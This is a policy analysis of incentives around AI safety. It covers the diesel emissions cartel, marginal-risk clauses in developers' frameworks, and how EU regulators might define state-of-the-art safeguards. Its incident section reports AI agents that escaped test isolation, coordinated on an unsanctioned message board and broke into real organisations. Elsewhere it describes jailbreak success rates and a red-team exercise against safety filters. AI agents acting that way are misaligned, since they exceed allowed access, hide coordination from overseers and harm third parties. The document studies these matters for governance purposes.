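The fines totalled €875,189,000, according to Autovista24's *Emissions-cartel manufacturers fined by European Commission* (2021). Volkswagen's share was about €502 million, which leaves roughly €373 million for BMW. Daimler had revealed the cartel and paid nothing, avoiding a fine that Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* puts at about €727 million. The Commission reduced the fines by 20% because this was its first cartel decision based solely on a restriction of technical development. Volkswagen received a further 45% reduction for cooperating, and the companies received 10% for settling.

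BMW settled but disputed how serious the conduct was. BMW Group's *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* argues that the company always built tanks well above the sizes discussed, and that the Commission acknowledged this in its decision. Euronews (2021) quotes the company as calling the original allegations "exaggerated and unjustified". The decision does not establish how much cleaner the cars would otherwise have been. In its letter, the Commission describes the conduct as "by its very nature" capable of restricting competition, so the case did not depend on measuring the effect on emissions.

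The carmakers were coordinating on performance beyond what a fixed legal limit required, so a cleaner car from one of them would not automatically have raised the others' legal duties, as it might have under a moving standard. Companies have more to gain from this kind of agreement when the best performer's conduct can become a legal duty for all of them.

The size of Daimler's saving shows one weakness of such agreements, since any member can escape a fine by reporting the others first. But a handful of AI developers might not need an agreement. They can read each other's safety frameworks and each decide not to promise more than the rest. Competition law generally allows companies to adapt independently to what they see their competitors doing.

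### Where lawful safety cooperation ends

The Commission's letter also lists cooperation that its competition department saw no reason to pursue. MLex reported that Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, expected the letter to guide companies outside the cartel as well. The letter does not formally bind the Commission, but the reasons it gives are quite specific.

The carmakers were allowed to jointly develop software for controlling the AdBlue dose because each company set the data for its own cars. They could set minimum quality requirements for parts because each remained free to demand more. They could also discuss how much AdBlue filling stations would need, as long as they shared only anonymised and combined figures. They could take a common position on future legislation if they used it to influence lawmakers and not to coordinate what they sold.

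American law made a similar distinction. The original 1969 decree prohibited the companies from sharing confidential information on emission controls and from conspiring to present a common position to regulators, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) relaxed these terms, allowing joint research and joint statements to regulators. It still banned agreements to delay emission-control devices, to restrict a company's choice of installation date, or to refrain from filing individual statements with a regulator.

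Applied to AI developers, these two documents suggest the following, although a real case would depend on its details.

| Cooperation between developers | Parallel in the car cases | Probable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Building shared software for filters | Joint software for AdBlue dosing | Lawful if each developer decides how strict its own filter is |
| Agreeing on a minimum test for biological misuse | Minimum quality requirements for parts | Lawful if each remains free to test further |
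| Sending the AI Office a joint reply on planned guidance | Common position on legislation | Lawful if each can also reply separately |
| Agreeing how many attacks in 100 a filter may let through | Agreed tank sizes | Unlawful if it discourages anyone from doing better |
| Agreeing not to introduce a new safeguard before a set date | The alleged delay of 1961 | Unlawful |

The main difference is between agreeing on a minimum and agreeing on a maximum. Meetings become risky when companies tell each other about unannounced safeguards. A developer can warn its competitors that a jailbreak works without telling them how strict its next filter will be.

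An agreement to slow the development of more capable models would be harder to classify. It would restrict technical development, as the diesel agreement did, but its purpose would be to reduce danger. Developers would be unwise to rely on their good intentions and would probably want approval from the authorities first.

### Evidence that the standard for AI has risen

In 2025 several developers adopted stronger safeguards against biological misuse within about three months, according to their own announcements. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May with additional filters aimed at chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, because it could not rule out that the model needed them. On 17 July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and treated it as its first model with "High" biological capability, which triggered additional safeguards under its framework. In August Google reported that Gemini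 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and described further mitigations. xAI's model card for Grok 4, published the same month, described filters for questions about biological and chemical weapons.

This order could mean that a leader raised the standard and others followed, or that several companies' models became dangerous at about the same time and each company applied its own policy. In February 2025, three months before Anthropic's release, OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, so it had probably started preparing by then. The AI Act's duties for these models also began on 2 August 2025, which gave every developer in the European market the same deadline.

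OpenAI's response to Anthropic in September 2026 is clearer evidence of one firm following another. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that committed the company to embedded evaluators, who are outside testers working within the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then pledged to match that commitment, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Because Altman referred to Anthropic's commitment, it is less likely that the two firms were responding separately to the same cause.

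However, Altman matched a promise, which companies can do much faster than they can match a working safeguard. The promise's value will depend on what the evaluators can see, whether they can publish their findings, and who can dismiss them. In the model, a quick match also makes going first less of a disadvantage, because the leader no longer carries a burden that its main competitor avoids.

### Evidence of stalling and shared weakness

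The breaches of 2026 concern the barriers that keep a model inside its test environment, a safeguard that received less public attention. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

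Two weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Reuters reported a fourth incident at Anthropic in September.

Two of the companies most likely to serve as benchmark firms had the same kind of weakness at the same time. A regulator that asked in June whether OpenAI's test environments were as secure as Anthropic's might have found nothing wrong with either, because comparing competitors cannot reveal a fault they all share. This does not show that anyone held back an improvement, since both companies may have overlooked the same problem.

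*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers outside the companies, found that emerging safety practices for the most advanced models often depart from established risk management and may even undermine it. The paper sorts the field's open problems into three groups: a lack of scientific consensus, conflict with established risk management, and poor implementation where experts do agree. Incentives are the most natural explanation for poor implementation. They explain less where nobody yet knows what works, and stronger competition or tougher enforcement would not supply the missing research.

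Independent ratings might show whether company policies are improving. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, grades developers in its AI Safety Index. The grades cover a company's overall safety practice, including its framework.

| Developer | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
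| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |

Over that year Anthropic, the leader, and xAI each rose by one step, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta rose by more. SaferAI, a non-profit that rates risk management at AI companies, found a similar pattern between October 2024 and July 2025. xAI rose from 0% to 18% and Meta from 14% to 22%, while Anthropic's score fell, though at 35% it was the highest in July. These results look more like other firms catching up than like a ratchet, in which the best performer would keep raising the standard.

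The ratings are too crude to show whether the standard has stalled. SaferAI made its method more detailed between the two rounds, which explains part of the change in scores. Google DeepMind's score fell in SaferAI's ratings but rose in the Future of Life Institute's. Both series end too early to reflect Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause.

### What so few cases can show

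Most of this evidence comes from about five companies, and most of it is what they chose to publish. A company that reports a breach may have weaker barriers than its competitors, or it may just have more people checking the logs. Until outsiders can inspect all the companies in the same way, counting reported incidents could penalise the most honest company.

Such a sample cannot show how often a leader's improvement spreads or how much of the improvement the law caused, but it can disprove general claims. Anthropic added its filters ten weeks before the AI Act's duties began, which shows that developers can improve a safeguard before a law requires it. The breaches show that what the leading companies do is not always good enough.

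### Is progress stalled or only hidden?

A developer could reply that its safeguards are improving in ways outsiders cannot see. Developers have good reasons for secrecy, since a detailed description of a filter helps people evade it and a new method may be commercially valuable. Ratings based on published documents would miss unpublished improvements, and a company that stopped publishing details for security reasons would appear to get worse.

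This is a fair objection to the ratings, but secrecy and the ratchet effect are hard to separate. A company that fears having to keep a safeguard permanently can avoid that risk by not disclosing how well the safeguard works. It could cite security or trade secrets as a respectable reason for its silence. In the smog case, the states alleged that the carmakers had agreed to restrict publicity about their research.

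Hidden progress still protects the public from the company's own model, but it does little to raise a moving standard, because other developers cannot copy a method they don't know about and a claimant cannot cite it in court. The breaches also count somewhat against the objection, because if the companies had much better barriers than they described in public, those barriers failed at both companies.

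The AI Office is better placed to find out than outside researchers. It can request a developer's internal descriptions of its safeguards and compare them over several years with what the developer has published. If the internal records show steady improvement while the public frameworks stayed vague, secrecy is the better explanation. If they show that engineers built a stronger filter, found it affordable and left it switched off while competitors had nothing similar, the incentive to hold back is the more likely cause.

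## Clauses that let safeguards fall to a competitor's level

Several safety frameworks allow a developer to lower its own safeguards when a competitor releases a dangerous model with weaker safeguards. Researchers and regulators call such a provision a marginal-risk clause. Under it, the developer considers only the risk that its model adds to the risk other models already create.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares components of company policies, including commitments to stop deploying a model if dangerous capabilities emerge before the safeguards are ready. A marginal-risk clause can release a company from this commitment because of what a competitor does.

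### What the frameworks allow

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has the most detailed clause. It applies when another developer produces a system with "High" or "Critical" capability, the framework's two upper levels, without comparable safeguards. After rigorously confirming this, OpenAI may relax the safeguards it requires for that kind of risk, but only if it judges that the overall risk of severe harm will not meaningfully increase. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are. An internal safety group makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

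Anthropic's 2025 policy put its clause in a footnote. The trigger was broader, because a competitor only had to be about to pass a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate, but it set no minimum for its own safeguards.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is more general. The company says its measures protect society only if other developers provide similar protection, and that whether it adopts them may depend on what those developers do.

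Meta's February 2025 framework built the comparison with other models into its risk thresholds, so a separate exception was unnecessary. A model reached the highest risk level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a competitor's model offered the same help, Meta could argue that its own model did not uniquely enable the scenario, so the strictest duties would not apply.

| Framework | What triggers the lower standard | What the company undertakes to make public | Minimum that remains |
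|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A competitor's highly capable system without comparable safeguards | The adjustment, and information showing that OpenAI is still more protective | Safeguards better than that competitor's |
| Anthropic, 2025 (since replaced) | A competitor that has passed, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards | An acknowledgement of the overall risk | None stated |
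| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other developers' failure to adopt similar measures | Nothing specific to this case | None stated |
| Meta, February 2025 | The availability of equivalent help elsewhere | Nothing specific to this case | None stated |

xAI's framework of August 2025 includes a criterion that works differently. The company aims to keep its model from answering more than 1 in 20 restricted questions, and that figure stays the same whatever competitors release. xAI can still amend it, of course.

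All these companies judge for themselves whether the conditions are met. The clauses may also weaken the American disclosure laws. New York and Illinois require developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, but a developer whose framework already contains a marginal-risk clause could argue that using the clause doesn't change the framework.

### Anthropic's policy of February 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced a policy that had committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company now relies more on published plans for safety work, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and on Risk Reports about its models.

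To apply its marginal-risk clause, OpenAI has to find out how badly a competitor protects its model, whereas Anthropic has to find out how advanced the competitor is to apply its new condition. As Semafor describes that condition, even a competitor with excellent safeguards could remove Anthropic's reason to pause.

Suppose a company regards three months as a significant lead (an invented figure). If it is six months ahead and its safeguards are not ready, it can stop for about three months before its lead is too small to meet the condition. If it is one month ahead, it does not stop. Two equally advanced companies with the same condition will both continue, even if each would prefer that both stopped. The commitment therefore has the least effect in a close race, when developers are under the most pressure to cut corners.

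The condition exists because a company with a one-month lead does the world very little good by pausing. A competitor soon reaches the same capability, perhaps with weaker safeguards, and the company that paused has less money and influence to improve matters. That is a serious argument against an unconditional promise to pause. But it would also support a promise to pause if competitors did the same, and a condition based on the company's lead does not offer competitors that promise.

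### How much one developer's restraint achieves

The case for marginal-risk clauses is clearest when attackers know which model is less protected. Suppose a competitor's model relies on refusal training and lets through 40 attacks in 100, while the leading developer's filter lets through 4. If every attacker uses the competitor's model, 40 in 100 attacks succeed whether or not the leader has a filter. The filter still costs money and blocks some harmless biology questions, and researchers with legitimate questions may also switch to the less protected model.

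The result changes if attackers behave differently. The table shows how many of 100 attackers succeed, using the same invented rates.

| What attackers do | Leader keeps its filter | Leader drops its filter |
|---|---|---|
| All choose the weaker model | 40 | 40 |
| Half use each model, without knowing which is weaker | 22 | 40 |
| All try both models, and the same jailbreaks work on both | 40 | 40 |
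| All try both models, and success on one is unrelated to success on the other | 42 | 64 |

In the last row, an attacker fails only if both models stop the attack. The chance of that is 0.60 × 0.96, or about 58%, with the filter and 0.60 × 0.60, or 36%, without it. A second weak model therefore helps even well-informed attackers, unless it has the same weaknesses as the first. The argument for relaxing safeguards also assumes that the two models are equally useful once an attacker gets past the safeguards. If the leader's model gives better laboratory advice, 40 successes with it are worse than 40 with the competitor's.

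Accidents are different again, because users don't seek out bad advice. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis of company policies by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, gives harmful health advice and assistance with suicide attempts as examples of risks that probably grow with the number of users. Suppose a developer handles a billion conversations a month and gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation per million. If it relaxes its safeguards to match a competitor's rate of three per million, 2,000 more people a month receive such advice, and the competitor's users are no safer.

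The case for relaxing a safeguard is strongest for deliberate misuse by people who can easily switch to an equally capable model, and weak for accidents. A clause that covers every risk in a framework therefore goes further than the argument supports.

Even for deliberate misuse, a developer may not know enough about its competitor to apply the clause correctly. GovAI stresses that it is hard to evaluate a competitor's model accurately or to be sure that its mitigations are weaker. For example, a developer's testers might get 40 of 100 attacks past a competitor's model in an afternoon without discovering that the competitor closes accounts after repeated attempts. If real attackers succeed against the competitor only 10 times in 100, and the developer relaxes its own safeguards until 39 in 100 attacks succeed, it will sincerely but wrongly believe that it is still more careful than its competitor.

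The competitor could then cite the developer's weaker safeguards under its own marginal-risk clause. GovAI warns that comparing risk with competitors could erode safety standards even when the other conditions for relaxing them are met.

### How small increases add up

If a clause permits only a small increase in risk each time, its safety depends on what the developer measures the increase against.

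Suppose the first model lets through 4 attacks in 100, and each new model may be up to 10% worse than the most recent model from any developer. The second model can let through 4.4 attacks and the third 4.84. After *n* further releases, the permitted rate is

4 × 1.1ⁿ

If each release may instead be 10% worse than the first model, the limit is always 4.4.

| Further releases | Limit measured against the previous release | Limit measured against the first model |
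|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 6.4 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 10.4 | 4.4 |
| 20 | 26.9 | 4.4 |
| 24 | 39.4 | 4.4 |

Five developers that each release two models a year would reach the last row in less than two and a half years. By then the permitted rate would be almost ten times the original and close to that of refusal training alone, although no release would be more than 10% worse than the one before it. Cutting the permitted increase to 5% would only delay this to about the 47th release.

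OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the competitor it cites prevents this kind of drift but allows a sudden drop. If four developers each let through 4 attacks in 100 and a fifth lets through 40, the first four could in principle all move to 39. The separate condition on overall risk would have to stop them. But each company would assess its own change, and after three had moved, the fourth could say that its filter no longer made much difference.

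A fixed baseline also has to be a fixed level of risk, because a particular model can become more dangerous over time. If someone discovers a jailbreak that raises the reference model's rate from 4 in 100 to 30 in 100, a new model with a rate of 33 in 100 would be only 10% worse than the reference. The rule therefore needs either a number that does not change or a way to disqualify a reference model that turns out to be unsafe.

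### The Code's own comparisons

The Code contains two tests that compare one model with another. Under Appendix 2, a provider can do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a safe reference model. For example, the provider need not arrange independent external evaluations.

The reference model must have been on the market before the Code's safety chapter appeared, or have gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The provider also needs enough information about the model's capabilities, behaviour and safeguards, and there must be no other reason to think the model's risk is unacceptable. The Code assumes a provider knows enough about its own models. For a competitor's model, the provider would need the same kind of information, which companies rarely share with each other.

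The provider then compares the new model with the reference, one risk at a time. Lighter tests must not suggest that the new model could cause harm in a materially different way. Its scores on suitable state-of-the-art benchmarks must not exceed the reference model's by more than a negligible margin of error. The provider must also know of no other difference that would foreseeably increase the risk, and must allow a safety margin for what it does not know.

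This is almost the reverse of a marginal-risk clause. Under Appendix 2, a developer compares its model with a safe one and does less testing, whereas under OpenAI's clause it compares its model with a dangerous one and applies weaker safeguards.

Drift is still possible, because Appendix 2 lets providers disregard minor capability increases that do not materially raise the risk. Suppose model B is slightly more capable than reference model A, and a provider wants to compare model C with B. This seems to be allowed only if B's reduced assessment counts as the full process, in which case each model could become the reference for the next. The AI Office could prevent this by requiring providers to compare every later model with A, or to carry out a full assessment after a certain number of steps.

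Appendix 2 does cover reference models that turn out to be unsafe. If a reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another that justifies the earlier conclusion. Otherwise it must treat the dependent models as subject to the whole chapter and complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. Suppose a provider released models B and C on the strength of model A's assessment, then learned in March that A could help novices with a biological weapon. It would have until September to redo the work. Six months is a long time to leave such models under reduced scrutiny, although the provider must still meet its other duties in the meantime, such as updating a Model Report when its case for acceptable risk has weakened.

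The other comparison is in Commitment 6, on protecting model weights. A model is exempt from the whole commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is freely available. This exemption is much closer to a marginal-risk clause, because the downloadable model does not have to be safe.

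That reasoning is sound if the downloadable model is better at everything that matters. But a thief might prefer the weaker model if the downloadable model's developer removed dangerous biology from the training data and the weaker model's developer did not. The exemption refers to "capabilities" without specifying which ones, so a careful reading would compare the dangerous capabilities separately instead of using an overall score.

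| Test | What the model is compared with | Must the other model be safe? | What the provider may do less of |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's marginal-risk clause | A competitor's highly capable system | No, its weak safeguards are the trigger | Safeguards against the same kind of risk |
| Appendix 2 | A safe reference model | Yes | Assessment |
| Commitment 6 exemption | A more capable downloadable model | No | Protection of the weights |

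The exemption has one advantage over the company clauses because its premise rarely stops being true. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. But a competitor that runs its model on its own servers can add a filter later, which would remove the reason for relaxing everyone else's safeguards. A well-drafted marginal-risk clause would therefore have an end date or require the developer to restore its safeguards once the competitor improves its own.

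### The AI Office's position

The Code has no general marginal-risk clause for safeguards, and several of its provisions are hard to reconcile with one. According to the text published by the European Commission, providers adopt frameworks to ensure that the systemic risks "stemming from their models" are acceptable. If a model helps someone build a weapon, that risk stems from the model even if another model would have given the same help. A provider must also describe and justify its criteria for acceptable risk in its framework and log how and why it changes the framework, so it could not openly add a marginal-risk clause without giving the AI Office a reason.

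A provider could reply that duties under the AI Act also depend partly on what other models can do. The Code's chairs wanted the Commission to enforce the duties only for risks specific to the most advanced models. The provider might argue that once an openly downloadable model can give the same dangerous help, that risk is no longer specific to the most advanced models. This argument seems better suited to deciding which models the duties cover than how well a covered model must be protected. Otherwise, the release of one dangerous model could remove every other provider's duties.

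The AI Office discussed the clauses with the Code's signatories on 17 July 2026, at the fourth meeting of their taskforce. The clauses would let a provider consider deploying unsafe models if competitors began to push the frontier of capabilities by doing so. The Office held that providers could invoke them only in exceptional circumstances and under "appropriate evidentiary and procedural safeguards". This account comes from Uuk's (2026) summary of the Office's report of the meeting, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*.

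Other accounts differ in how strict they make the conditions sound. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) also refers to "appropriate safeguards". Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026), a German trade-press article that dates the Office's report to 3 August, describes the conditions as strict. It adds that a provider must document which competitor's model it is using as a reference, and that the Office may reject the evidence. These requirements would be sensible, but neither Uuk nor CADE mentions them, so they may be the magazine's interpretation. The article also reports that the Office has not yet presented a final method for deciding whether a competitor's model is less safe.

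The Office thus accepted that a marginal-risk clause can belong in a signatory's framework, which a strict reading of "acceptable" might have ruled out. Its position also gives it grounds to object to a clause like Google DeepMind's, which specifies neither evidence nor a procedure. OpenAI's clause is closer to the Office's position, since it requires confirmation, a public announcement and a comparison with the other developer. But the Office was reporting on a discussion, and a provider could dispute whether such a report counts as the guidance that signatories agreed to follow when interpreting the Code.

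"Exceptional" is also difficult to apply without a definition. With 5 to 15 providers releasing new models every few months, one of them will often have weaker safeguards than the rest. If that is enough, the exception will be available most of the time. The Office could limit the exception to cases where the competitor's model is at least as capable, attackers can obtain it, and its developer has declined to fix it. The Office could also require providers to notify it before relaxing their safeguards, so that it could first ask the competitor to improve its own. This would often be the better remedy when the competitor is also subject to the AI Act, because the Office, unlike the provider, can order corrective measures.

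## Who decides what the state of the art is, and on what evidence

Neither the AI Act nor the Code specifies how the AI Office should decide which safeguards or tests count as the state of the art, who settles disagreements, or how soon a provider must adopt a better one. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the Office is enforcing definitions it has little power over, because providers still partly set the criteria for compliance and safety. For example, providers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without prescribing them.

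The Code doesn't specify who settles a dispute over what counts as state of the art, and such a dispute could start over something as small as the choice of one test. For example, an official might read about a new test for sandbagging that two university groups have tried, and ask a provider why it used an older one. The provider might reply that two groups are too few to establish the state of the art, and either side could be right.

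### A proposal to let the wider field decide

The most detailed answer so far is an April 2026 memo from The Future Society and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University. Experts on AI and other high-risk fields discussed an early version in October 2025.

They conclude that the wider community of experts, including academics and civil society, has to validate a method as state of the art. Providers' acceptance cannot make it so, because the Code places the state of the art beyond what providers accept as best practice. Anyone, including a provider, can advance the state of the art if the evidence is robust. For example, peer reviewers might confirm the findings, another team might reproduce them, or a group of experts might give structured judgements.

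This conclusion does not strictly follow, since "beyond best practice" might only mean that a method works better, regardless of who has noticed. But a regulator can't act until someone notices, and under the memo's reading a provider can't certify its own test as advanced.

A measure would have to meet three criteria, which The Future Society bases on EU legal precedent. Availability means that providers can technically adopt the measure, much as EU pollution law requires of "available" techniques. Proportionality means that the measure lies on what The Future Society calls the "optimal frontier of effectiveness and burden", with heavier burdens justified where the risk is high or uncertain. Verifiability means that independent people can check claims about the measure from clear documentation and reproduce the results of any experiments the provider ran.

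The memo also sets out a three-step process. First, someone looks for gaps, such as a new risk that existing measures do not address. Ziosi and colleagues have already done some of this work in a paper that identifies who is best placed to address the field's open problems and comes with a living online repository. Second, anyone with a solution shares the evidence with the AI Office, which would need secure channels to receive it. Third, the Office decides whether the solution meets the criteria and announces the result. If necessary, the Scientific Panel, a body of independent experts, helps it decide. The Office would keep a public register of state-of-the-art measures, with restricted access to sensitive details.

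A dated register would help the regulator prove when a method became the state of the art, and it would give providers fair notice. But providers might treat the register as a complete list. If the Office were a year behind in assessing submissions, a provider could ignore a year of research and cite the register as its excuse. The Office would have to make clear that an unlisted method can still be state of the art, though this would remove some of the certainty that makes a register attractive.

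### The criteria applied to Anthropic's filters

Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers" are a useful test case because the company has published a good deal about them. Anthropic writes a list of permitted and forbidden content, uses a model to generate examples of both, and trains the filters on those examples. In early 2025 it reported that the filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks in an automated test from 86% to 4.4%, while requiring 23.7% more computing and raising the share of ordinary conversations that the model refused by 0.38 percentage points.

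The method seems to meet the availability criterion. Anthropic described how to train the filters, and a competitor with its own model could write its own list and generate its own examples.

Proportionality is harder to apply than it looks, because a measure falls off the frontier only if another is at least as effective and no more burdensome. In the earlier example of three safeguards, refusal training let through 40 attacks in 100 and blocked 1 harmless question in 100. The filter let through 4 attacks and blocked 2 harmless questions, while the monitor of the model's internal activity let through 3 and blocked 12. None of these beats another on both counts, so all three lie on the frontier, even though refusal training stops far fewer attacks than the other two.

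To choose among them, the AI Office has to decide how many blocked questions it would accept to stop one more attack. Call that number *w*, with both quantities counted per 100. The best safeguard is the one with the lowest total of

*w* × (attacks that succeed) + (harmless questions blocked)

The totals are 40*w* + 1 for refusal training, 4*w* + 2 for the filter and 3*w* + 12 for the monitor. The filter has the lowest total whenever *w* is between 1/36 and 10. So the Office would need only a rough value of *w* here, and two officials with very different views could agree on the filter, though they would disagree in closer cases.

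Other safety law offers a way to give risk more weight than cost. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* connects the Act's use of "state-of-the-art" with precaution, proportionality and the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". In British workplace safety law, where that principle developed, an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. If the same approach were applied to AI, *w* would be high for biological weapons and lower for rude answers.

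Anthropic's evidence is weakest on verifiability, although it is better than most. In an early trial, 183 outsiders spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a prototype of the filters without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that extracts answers to all the forbidden questions. That prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. When Anthropic put an improved version online in February 2025, four people got through all eight of its levels within about a week, one of them with a universal jailbreak. But Anthropic chose the model, the questions and the grading method, and the 4.4% figure comes from its own test.

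On this evidence, the Office could reasonably list "separate filters on questions and answers" as a state-of-the-art measure against biological misuse, but it could not list the 4.4% figure until someone independent had repeated the test. A competitor could satisfy the first kind of entry with a cheap filter that catches very little, but it would have to build a good one to meet an entry that included a figure and a named test. Such tests are scarce, and *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, an external study for the European Commission, describes the current range of safety benchmarks as still in development.

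A register entry for a filter would mainly strengthen the Office's argument under recital (a). An entry for an evaluation method would have more force because the Code's wording on testing is stricter.

### Methods that are secret or expensive

The memo allows partial disclosure where full disclosure would raise security concerns or make the method less effective. For instance, a developer could explain how it trains a filter but withhold the examples that would help people evade it. Partial disclosure works less well when the method itself is secret, because competitors cannot adopt it and outside teams cannot reproduce it. The restricted part of the register could be open to independent testers, but opening it to competitors would discourage providers from submitting their best safeguards.

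The Office could instead publish the result and a general description, such as "a filter of this type stops 95 in 100 attacks in test T", and let competitors try to match it in their own way. If capable competitors tried and failed, the Office would have good reason to doubt that the measure was available to them.

When cost is a factor in setting the standard, it matters whose budget counts. Brundage, in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, judged that big companies could mostly comply with the draft's most intensive requirements. Small companies may not be able to. If a laboratory study of biological misuse costs €3 million (an invented figure), a company with €30 billion in annual revenue spends 0.01% of it on the study, while a start-up with €30 million spends 10%, even though the start-up's model may be just as dangerous.

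It makes more sense to vary the duty with the model's risk than with the company's wealth. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., 2026) relates its approach to the Code's provisions under which lighter tests determine whether a provider needs more extensive ones. A start-up whose model fails a basic virology quiz would not have to pay for a laboratory study, but one whose model passes would have to find the money or a partner. Several authors work for the AI Office, but the European Commission notes that the paper does not represent the Office's views or commit it to anything.

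A public institute could also run the expensive study for several providers. Otherwise, a rich company might submit a costly method partly because smaller competitors would struggle to pay for it. The Office would then have to check whether a cheaper method gives the same information.

### A working method from IT security

The same problem has existed in German IT security law since 2015, when parliament required operators of critical infrastructure to protect their systems in line with the state of the art. TeleTrusT, a German association of IT security firms, users and researchers, published a guideline on the phrase in 2016. It published an English edition in 2019 with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The guideline covers measures such as multi-factor authentication and email encryption.

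TeleTrusT's experts rate each measure on how widely specialists recognise it and how well it has worked in practice. The two ratings place it on a chart whose three zones follow the formulas in *Kalkar*. A new and largely untried measure falls under science and research. One with fairly strong recognition and some record of use is state of the art, and one that nearly everyone recognises and has used for years falls under the generally recognised rules of technology.

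On this chart, the monitor from the earlier example would count as research, because only its inventor has tried it. The filter, with two users and published results, would probably be state of the art. Refusal training, which all six providers use, would come close to the recognised rules.

The ratings are easy to produce and explain, and they need no common test of effectiveness. They also show how a measure can move from one zone to the next, which the Code's definitions do not. But they measure how mature a safeguard is, and a mature safeguard can be ineffective. Refusal training scores well for recognition and use even though 40 in 100 attacks get past it, unless the experts interpret "proved itself in practice" very strictly. The memo's criteria have the opposite weakness, because they compare effectiveness with burden but do not expressly require a record of use. An AI register could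 usefully record both maturity and effectiveness.

The raters also have different incentives. Many of TeleTrusT's members sell security products to the firms that have to comply, so they gain if the standard rises. AI developers mostly build their own safeguards and bear the cost themselves. If independent companies started selling filters and evaluations, they would probably push the standard up, and a regulator would have to watch for exaggerated claims about their products.

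### Surveys and catalogues

Asking experts directly is quicker. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts about 27 measures. More than 60% of them agreed on the top-ranked measures in each of four risk areas, and more than 40% also chose these measures for their preferred combination. The top-ranked measures included reporting safety incidents, assessing a model's risks before release, and having third parties audit it before release.

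A regulator could use such a survey to decide which kinds of measures to examine first. It is weaker evidence in a dispute with a particular provider, because agreement that audits work does not establish which audits are good enough. The result depends on whom the researchers invite, and a 60% threshold can leave a large minority unconvinced. The survey dates from 2024, before most of the filters and incidents described in earlier sections.

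Company documents are another source of evidence. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* compared them with a draft of the Code and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the safety and security measures. These passages are good evidence against a provider's claim that a measure is unheard of. But they only show what companies write, and the state of the art has to go further than what providers already accept.

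*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) aims to list the sources of risk in general-purpose AI and the methods, experimental and state-of-the-art, for managing them. Regulators could use this catalogue as a first draft of a register, but someone would have to keep it current. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) raises the same problem with the OECD's catalogue of tools and metrics, and proposes that Europe's standards bodies maintain a repository of best practices. Each entry would link a practice and its limitations to the risks it addresses. The proposal concerns a different duty, the robustness of AI systems. It also treats the state of the art as widely accepted good practice, so copying it for the Code would lower the standard.

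### Standards committees

European law already has an official way to spell out "state of the art" in detail, the harmonised standard. The guide *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022, updated July 2025) describes the process for the AI Act. The Commission sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations. Experts from national standards bodies draft the text in a joint committee called JTC21, the national bodies comment and then vote, and CEN and CENELEC publish the standard. The Commission then assesses it and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption of conformity applies only after that citation.

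Anyone can take part in principle, but national committees typically charge a fee, and CEN and CENELEC do not pay the experts for their time. University labs and charities usually cannot send someone to meetings for two years, as a large company easily can. Some public money helps smaller groups attend, but Pouget and colleagues report criticism that well-resourced technology companies dominate the process and that it happens in private. The experts must work for the benefit of the European community as a whole, even where this conflicts with their employers' wishes. They are also not allowed to reveal what is in the working drafts.

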